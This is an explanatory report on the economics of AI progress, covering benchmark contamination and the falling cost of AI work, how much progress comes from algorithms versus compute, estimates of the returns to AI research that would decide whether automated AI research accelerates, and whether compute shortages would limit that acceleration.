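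The bigger worry is that benchmark scores exaggerate what cheap models can do. A small model could match a human-level system on every published test and still be a much worse researcher. Epoch AI acknowledges that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It also acknowledges that a model below some size may be unable to act as a capable general agent, however it is trained. It considers its own earlier data on token prices less than ideal evidence, partly because some models may have trained on the test questions.

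Zhu's estimate of how fast token prices fall can depend heavily on whether questionable benchmarks are included. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on his scale behaved differently for models from different years, which is consistent with contamination. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated annual fall in token prices from 59% to 32% when Zhu took the capability scores at face value. In his preferred analysis, the estimate dropped from 40% to 29%, a difference small enough to be noise.

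The cost also falls unevenly. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, mainly because of a few cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall at all. A company waiting for human-level AI to become affordable might see the cost barely change for months and then drop sharply with a single release.

Lower prices are also a poor substitute for reliability. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, an assumption from a 2025 paper by Ord that Tadepalli also draws on. If its 50% time horizon is one hour, it completes an eight-hour task only once in 256 attempts on average. If each hour it attempts costs a tenth as much as an hour of human work, retrying until it succeeds is cheaper than hiring a person only for tasks of up to 3.3 hours, even if checking is free. Either cutting the cost another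 tenfold or doubling the time horizon would raise that limit to 6.6 hours. The parity dates in the table therefore apply to a system that can already do the job reliably.

### Do high running costs persist?

Ord objects to extrapolating the growth in time horizons without considering the cost of the work. If hourly costs keep rising, AI might become able to do a month-long project well before it is cost-effective to use AI for one.

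Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that high running costs are real but temporary. Ord's analysis of hourly costs included only models that were state of the art at release, so it couldn't show how much cheaper the same ability became later. Epoch AI roughly estimated that the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but said the decline might slow.

Epoch AI has the stronger argument about any fixed level of ability, including human level. Even at the software-only rate, an AI that costs 100 times as much as a human would cost the same as a human within about four years. Ord's concern still applies to anyone who always needs the best system available, which may well include AI companies competing to make the next discovery. Epoch AI also expects smaller models to catch up quickly with today's best. A company could then choose between a few of the newest AI researchers and many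 copies of last year's, and the better choice would depend on how well having more researchers makes up for their lower ability.

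## How much AI progress comes from better algorithms rather than more compute?

Better algorithms account for roughly half of recent AI progress, and growth in training compute for most of the rest. The split is very uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year. The split also doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because some of the most valuable improvements only help in large training runs, and researchers need compute to find improvements.

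### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If the best method in 2024 took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model to a certain test score, and a better method took 2.5 × 10²³ a year later, algorithmic efficiency rose fourfold. A developer that still uses 10²⁴ operations now gets a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁴ with the old method, so its "effective compute" is 4 × 10²⁴. If its real compute also grew fourfold, its effective compute grew 16-fold.

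Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so most estimates define it as any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. That includes better training data as well as new model designs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

The effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate because the two have improved together. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 230 language models and estimated that algorithms had become about 20,000 times more efficient at predicting text over nine years, or threefold a year. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a later argument that correcting for the overlap with compute might reduce the total about tenfold, which would lower the annual rate to about 2.3-fold.

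Comparing models from the same family avoids some of this problem. Meta released its Llama models in several sizes, and within each generation the models share a training recipe, so differences between them should come mainly from compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used three generations of Llama in this way. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

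C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability for each unit increase in log F, the natural logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. For the Llama models, k averaged 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. A developer could therefore reduce log F by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year and still reach the same capability. That means dividing the compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

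### Why the estimates differ so much

A small error in k has a large effect on the sixfold estimate because k sits inside an exponential. When k is taken from one generation at a time, the estimate is fivefold for the original Llama, fourfold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1, with intervals running from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate therefore depends heavily on 12 models from one company.

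Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a similar method to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with METR's time horizons as the measure of capability. In the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, ten times as much training compute was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Frontier time horizons had been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. At the rate found within the two families, that would require effective compute to grow roughly 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold, which leaves about 3.5-fold for algorithms. The 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the result only weakly supports the threefold estimate from 2024.

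The estimates also measure different things. The 2024 figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Time horizons and benchmark scores also reflect later stages, such as the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If an estimate adjusts only for training compute, the whole gain is counted as algorithmic progress, including the part that comes from letting the model think for longer. This may help explain why Anson Ho's February 2026 estimate for the entire process of building a model is as high as tenfold a year.

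The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. It is for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up have an advantage over those at the frontier because they can distil a stronger model that someone else built. It isn't clear how much of the high estimate this explains. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis, but including them changed their estimate only from sixfold to fivefold. Following the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones had a larger effect, raising their estimate to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

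The estimates between 3- and 10-fold are more relevant than MIRI's to the speed of progress at a leading AI company, since the leader has no stronger model to copy. Narrowing that range would require data that AI companies no longer publish. Even the training compute of most important models since 2024 is uncertain.

### Dividing the credit

Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons (range 31% to 71%) to better algorithms, based on work by Whitfill and colleagues. These percentages are shares of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. The 46% figure corresponds to algorithmic efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year while training compute grows about 4.4-fold.

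Benchmark data show a similar split. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year, or 54% of the total. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it would have added about 0.25 units, which accounts for the rest. However, the contribution from algorithms could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about 20% to 90% of the total.

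The share from algorithms might have risen recently. In the same data, frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. If training compute was still adding 0.25 units a year, something else was adding 0.44. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate, and if they are the cause, some of that gain came from inference compute. I wouldn't rely heavily on the apparent acceleration, because the same statistical test also found one, on average, 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

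A share of 46% also doesn't mean progress would continue at 46% of its current speed if compute stopped growing. Suppose a company runs 10,000 experiments and finds a way to train its models with a third of the compute. The calculation counts the gain as algorithmic progress, although the company needed chips for the experiments that found it. Since experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, this probably matters in practice.

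Whitfill and colleagues build this dependence into their model. They assume that algorithmic efficiency A improves at a rate given by

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where E is experiment compute, λ describes how much extra experiment compute helps, and β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency too, and the growth of time horizons with it.

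This result follows from the assumption that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research. In the model, more or better researchers, human or AI, cannot speed up progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as an input, halving only the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45%, nearly as much as in the compute-only model.

### Gains that need large training runs

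All the estimates so far are based on the assumption that an algorithmic improvement saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations they removed from a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had each reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of two.

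The savings also overlapped. Moving from an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to a modern transformer with all the tested improvements cut the compute needed 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual savings. Even with allowances from other studies for untested improvements, such as better data, the total saving at small scale was below 100-fold, compared with the 2024 study's estimate of 22,000-fold.

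Much of the missing improvement seems to appear only at larger scales. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to about 10²² operations, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, and estimated the following savings:

- **352-fold** from replacing LSTMs with early transformers.
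- **3.7-fold** from the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which gives more of a compute budget to training data and less to the size of the model than the previous rule did.
- **2.6-fold** from all the other changes they included, whose savings were about the same at any scale.

Together these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on a log scale, and the transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88%. At a much smaller scale of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms might have improved only about 20-fold over the decade. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a 32-fold increase over ten years.

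*Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes much less of the progress to the transformer, about 20% of nine years' gains. But it notes that this estimate could be too low if the transformer made later increases in compute more productive, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found.

I think the experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but weak evidence for the figure of 352. The largest transformer in them had only 29 million parameters, so the figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and similar effort on LSTMs might have narrowed their disadvantage. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But their study ends in 2023,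 so it can't show whether more recent advances in reinforcement learning work the same way.

If gains do depend on scale, measured algorithmic progress can continue without anyone inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model is active for each token. Only the compute changes across the series, yet the algorithm appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, while it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

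### What if compute stopped growing?

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithmic efficiency A is useful only up to the amount of training compute T:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100 and A is 20, capability is 2,000. Raising A to 100 increases capability to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows. If AI progress works this way, automated researchers could design much better algorithms but would have to wait for new chips to benefit from them.

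Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more optimistic interpretation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for ways to get more from small training runs, as many university labs already do.

The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which gives this idea some support. All of that gain came after the invention of the transformer, and at a level of capability that is now very modest. Gundlach and colleagues found much smaller gains from the post-2017 changes they tested. Better data could explain part of the difference, since they didn't run experiments on data, and the original GPT-2 might have been trained inefficiently even by 2019 standards. Still, such a large gain at a fixed level of capability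 is hard to reconcile with the view that nearly all algorithmic progress requires ever-larger training runs.

My best guess is that algorithmic progress would slow but not stop if compute were held fixed. How much it would slow depends partly on whether AI researchers could make up for a lack of experiments, which is a separate question from how much algorithms have contributed so far.

### Can compute keep growing this fast?

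Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, though there is little data after 2024. The world's total AI computing capacity is growing more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year. If a leading developer's training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and world capacity 3.3-fold, the share of that capacity its training runs need would double every 2.2 years, unless the runs also became longer. Growth in training compute will therefore probably have to slow eventually, even if growth in chip production doesn't.

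Money is another constraint. If the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year, the rate *The Price of Progress* used, then growing capacity 3.3-fold a year requires spending to grow about 2.3-fold a year. Four years of such growth would raise Anthropic's annual compute bill from close to $40 billion now to over $1 trillion.

AI companies are already investing more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues. Their revenue has been roughly tripling each year, which could in principle support much more spending. But most of the money still comes from investors, and if they lost confidence, compute growth could slow well before the economy ran out of resources. Local opposition has been a smaller obstacle so far, though it led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three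 months of 2026.

In 2025, OpenAI projected that its compute would grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Whitfill and colleagues put these projections into their model and estimated that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown.

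The delays could be longer if extra compute has diminishing returns, and there is weak evidence from Llama and Qwen that it does. In a version of the model that allows for diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

More recent data make me doubt that time horizons follow compute this closely. The model relies on both having grown at a constant rate between 2019 and 2025. However, on METR's updated set of tasks, which Tadepalli uses, time horizons doubled every 196 days over that whole period but every 131 days from 2023. Unless compute growth sped up by a similar amount, something else must have contributed, such as reasoning models and the extra inference compute they use.

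In METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues expected a milder effect. They wrote that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms partly making up for it. They also thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up progress again. Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts assume no such automation, so they are best read as estimates of the effect of a compute slowdown if automated AI research doesn't compensate for it.

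## When does AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

AI that improves AI keeps accelerating only if its ability to do research grows faster than the research gets harder. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r stays above 1 after full automation, progress speeds up even without more chips or people. Most published estimates of r are above 1, but they are very uncertain and come from years when compute was growing fast.

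### A toy model

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. The papers make the software more efficient, and each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

Suppose the first doubling of the research workforce takes two papers, the second six and the third 18. One researcher writes the first two papers in two months. Two researchers then need three months to write the next six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the next 18. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

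Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. Research is still getting harder, but each doubling takes less time than the last: 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this continued forever, the software would double infinitely many times within eight months, which is impossible.

Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it needs more. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first example and about 1.7 in the second.

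### The equation behind r

Most of the literature uses an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. Chan and colleagues write it as follows:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

- **A** is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- **E** is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, adjusted for how good and how fast they are.
- **λ** describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
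- **β** describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

Whitfill and colleagues used an equation of the same form in their forecasts, but with experiment compute as E. Here E is labour, and the equation does not account for any shortage of compute or data.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, which is E^λ / A^β. If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as the software improves. With a β of 1, each doubling of quality halves the growth rate. Steady growth requires ever more research effort, as it has in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. When growth is steady, A grows λ/β times as fast as E, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, and this ratio is r.

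Full automation changes the equation because E now depends on A. If A measures inference efficiency, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. The growth rate becomes:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

This rises with A only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r is greater than 1.

When r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling in quality takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. That would be a remarkable coincidence, although Forethought suggests that people might keep progress close to this steady pace by tightening restrictions when it seemed too fast and loosening them when it seemed too slow. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and quality in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date.

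An r above 1 doesn't cause an explosion by itself. E also has to grow in proportion to A. According to Forethought, r has historically been about 7 for computing hardware, and was about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be too high. Chips still didn't improve explosively, because a better chip doesn't add a proportional number of chip designers.

That step is also only an approximation while people still do some of the research. For this case, Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. They multiply the returns to research by how much an increase in AI capability adds to research effort, and by how much an increase in algorithmic efficiency adds to capability. If the product is above 1, self-sustaining acceleration can begin before full automation. Their rough calibration suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

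### The initial jump and the later trend

The first human-level AI researchers could speed up progress a great deal even if r is below 1, because there would be so many of them. If λ is 0.5 and the effective workforce grows 1,000-fold, progress becomes about 32 times as fast (1,000^0.5). After this one-time jump, whether progress speeds up further or slows down depends on r.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) draws the same distinction with a different model. In this model, more compute, money or researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Self-amplification could begin unnoticed, since it would at first look like ordinary acceleration.

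How long a fading jump would last depends on r. Suppose software doubles in quality every 4.5 months before the jump, and about every four days just after it. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and progress slows to its old pace after about a year. By then the software is 1,000 times better, an improvement that would have taken nearly four years at the old pace. If r is 0.8, progress takes about four years to slow to its old pace, and by then the software is a trillion times better, if that much improvement is possible at all.

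In this example, r matters little at the start. The first thousandfold improvement takes about nine weeks if r is 0.8 and about five weeks if it is 1.2. These speeds are unrealistic, because training a model takes time and the researchers would need compute for their experiments. Still, the size of the jump may matter more than whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1.

Forethought gives a more modest example. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings add up to a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year, which Forethought thinks is similar to the current annual improvement in frontier AI from hardware and software combined. Progress would be "fizzling out", but it would still match today's pace for about a year with no new chips, starting from AI that could already do all AI research.

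Burtsev also points out that r for a single company can be misleading. Companies copy one another's ideas, hire one another's staff and use the same tools, so an improvement at one company can speed up research at another, and some of the resulting gains can then benefit the first. In his model, the industry can be self-amplifying even if no company would be on its own.

### Estimating r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. In a crude example from Forethought, the median algorithm in computer science became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. American employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees both grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, which Forethought says to take with an "especially large grain of salt".

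Forethought puts more weight on estimates from Epoch AI. In 2024, Epoch researchers including Ege Erdil fitted the Jones equation to data from several fields. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (an optimisation method), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. The range for computer vision, which Forethought considers the most relevant of the five, was 0.8 to 2.4.

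Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures to reach their own best guess. They thought r might be up to twice as high after counting improvements that multiply the benefits of better training, such as tools that let a model use other software. It might double again after counting new abilities as well as efficiency. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then reduced it to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' supply of compute was growing, though people often quote only the earlier range. The increases and the reduction are largely judgement calls, and the final range includes everything from a rapid fade to a strong acceleration.

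In a newer analysis, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared growth in research effort with growth in training efficiency for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They measured research effort by counting published papers. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning included values below 1, one as low as 0.38.

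Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without relying on papers, using the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. They estimated that compute accounted for about two-thirds of the research budget and weighted the two growth rates accordingly. Combined with threefold annual growth in training efficiency, this gives an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues get about 1 from similar data.

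These last two results depend heavily on the assumed speed of algorithmic progress, and the plausible range of speeds is wide enough to change the answer from "roughly on the line" to "strong acceleration". With Ho's later estimate of tenfold annual growth instead of threefold, the same calculation with OpenAI's data would give an r of about 2.

### Ten times faster in 17 months?

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress might speed up after full automation. They averaged the results from the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The calculation goes like this:

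1. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. For growth to become ten times as fast, the software has to double log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5, times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

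After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump from a larger workforce. With such a jump, progress would reach that pace sooner.

The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Chan and colleagues themselves write that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. If λ were 1.40, a workforce 1,000 times as large would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast, and software that had been doubling every 4.5 months would double every 12 minutes.

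The data also constrain r much more tightly than λ. When software and research effort both grow steadily, the equation fixes only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits as well as a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.505. To separate them, researchers would need to see how software progress responded when research effort sped up or slowed down. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they had to assume that the rate of progress was constant.

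r determines whether progress accelerates, and both r and λ affect how quickly. The exponent in the growth rate, λ − β, equals λ(1 − 1/r), so halving λ while keeping r the same halves the exponent. With a λ of 0.7 and the same r, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 doublings and 32 months.

The table shows the results for other values of r, again with a first doubling of 4.5 months and no initial jump.

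| r | Months until progress is ten times as fast, λ = 1.40 | Months, λ = 0.7 | Doublings of software quality needed, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | Never | Never | – |
| 1.1 | 48 | 94 | 52 |
| 1.39 | 17 | 32 | 17 |
| 1.9 | 11 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 | 7 |

With an r of 1.1 and a λ of 0.7, the 52 doublings amount to an improvement of more than four quadrillion times. An r of 1.9, about the central estimate for language models, requires only a thousandfold improvement.

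The starting pace matters too. The 4.5-month first doubling is based on Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. If efficiency grows only threefold a year, the first doubling takes about 7.6 months, and the 32 months become 54.

Chan and colleagues' result is best read as an illustration of what their central estimates imply if nothing else slows progress. By the ninth doubling, the software would be doubling in about two weeks, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. The equation also predicts infinite progress less than two months after the tenfold speed-up, so it must stop being realistic by then, and probably does well before.

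### Did researchers or compute produce the gains?

The most serious objection to the estimates of r is that compute was growing throughout the period they cover. The more the gains depended on that growth, the lower r would be with a fixed stock of chips.

Studies of image recognition suggest how large this error might be. Davidson notes that Epoch AI found training efficiency doubling every nine months, while OpenAI, which measured progress at a fixed level of capability, found it doubling only every 16 months. Reducing the computer vision estimate of 1.4 in proportion would give about 0.8. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods and covered different years, but a correction of this size would change the prediction from acceleration to fading.

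Ho and Whitfill make an even larger correction. They consider a case in which a 1% increase in compute raises effective research effort by about two-thirds of a percent, and a 1% increase in labour raises it by one-third. In that case, doubling the number of AI researchers while compute stays fixed increases research effort by 26%. Progress then accelerates only if the uncorrected r is above 3, and none of their central estimates is close to that.

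Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If researchers can train the same model with half the compute, they can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. AI researchers might also catch more bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising experiments early and learn more from small models. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't show that the effect would be large enough. That depends largely on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the best models do.

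### Counting the wrong researchers

The number of papers published is a poor measure of the effort that goes into language models, because AI companies never publish a lot of their work and research in one field often helps another. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, a design feature that makes deep networks easier to train. The transformer uses it, but the idea owes a lot to computer vision research, which a count of language papers would miss.

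This problem could make the estimates either too high or too low. The error depends on how fast the missing effort grew, rather than how much of it there was. If software quality doubled every year and the number of papers in a field doubled every two years, r would appear to be 2. But if the total effort behind the progress doubled every year, r would be only 1.

Ho and Whitfill suspect that the estimate of r based on OpenAI's staff and compute is too low. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would reduce the growth of research effort and raise r. But academic ideas may contribute less than expected from their number, because many haven't been tested at the scale of frontier models.

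### More researchers or better ones?

The existing estimates of r for AI measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Some evidence suggests that the two improve at similar rates. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that image-recognition systems doubled in inference efficiency about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and in training efficiency about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. But language models may differ, and similar growth rates in one field don't show that extra research would improve both kinds of efficiency equally.

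A company could also use more efficient training to build a more capable model with the same chips. Chan and colleagues cover this case by assuming that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It is too pessimistic if many mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, because doubling training efficiency would then more than double the effective workforce.

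But it could also be too optimistic. Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. If doubling training efficiency makes a model only slightly better at research, effective labour grows more slowly than A, and r must be well above 1 for progress to accelerate. For example, if doubling A raises effective labour by only 41%, then E is proportional to A^0.5, and the threshold for r rises from 1 to 2.

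### Beyond the range of the data

Even a perfect estimate of r from past data might not apply after full automation. Economists developed the Jones model for whole economies, where the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An automated research department could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years, and nobody has tested the model with growth that fast.

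The equation wrongly puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. With infinitely many researchers, it predicts infinite progress in five minutes. But some discoveries have to come in sequence, and researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell in which the benefit of extra research effort depends on how good the software already is. In his model, a sudden increase in effort can't produce an arbitrarily large jump, but the parameters are harder to estimate.

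The value of r is also unlikely to stay the same. It must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do. Some parts of AI software may already be close to their limits. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, if the low-level code that runs a model uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

Forethought sees no good reason to expect software's overall limit to be just above the level of the first human-level AI researchers. Today's systems probably need far more computation to learn than a person uses by adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. This is a good argument that software progress could continue for many doublings, but a weaker argument that r will stay above 1, since returns could diminish steeply long before software reaches its limit.

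Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. They suggest, for example, giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and measuring how much algorithmic progress each makes. AI companies are best placed to do this, since testing new methods at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run. Even without new experiments, the companies could narrow the range for r considerably by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

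## Would a shortage of compute or data stop the acceleration?

A shortage of compute probably wouldn't prevent automated researchers from speeding up AI progress at first, but it could stop the speed-up from sustaining itself. Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether a new training method works, and a company can copy an AI researcher much faster than it can get more chips for those experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which is very fast growth but far smaller than a thousandfold increase in research labour.

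AI researchers could learn more from each experiment, but sceptics reply that this only helps for a while. Once experiments are about as informative as they can be, each new idea takes more of them than the last, because ideas keep getting harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, progress then slows down.

### How easily can labour replace compute?

Economists measure how easily one input makes up for a lack of another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. The usual production function with this property, giving equal weight to both inputs, is:

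F = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(K × L).

Suppose K stays at 1 and L rises to 1,000:

- If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and F is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2.
- If σ is 1, F is √1,000, or about 32.
- If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and F is (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266.

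The same extra labour therefore makes research either 2 or 266 times as productive. The table adds two values between 0.5 and 1, where much of the disagreement lies.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
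| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 25,000 | No limit |

Labour and compute are complements when σ is below 1, so adding labour can raise output only up to a limit for a given amount of compute. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

The table is too optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the chips needed to run the AI researchers. If the company had to use half its experiment compute to run the 1,000-fold workforce, output would fall from 32 to 22 with a σ of 1. With a σ of 0.5, it would fall from 2 to 1, so research would go no faster than before.

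σ also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, as Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, a high r isn't enough, because research effort eventually hits its ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if improvements got easier to find as software improved. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

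### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also made what they describe as the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Each observation is one company in one year. (The regressions report 27 observations, although these years add up to 25.)

The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for their research. Compute became much cheaper relative to AI researchers' wages over this period, so the change in compute per employee should show how readily companies swap one for the other.

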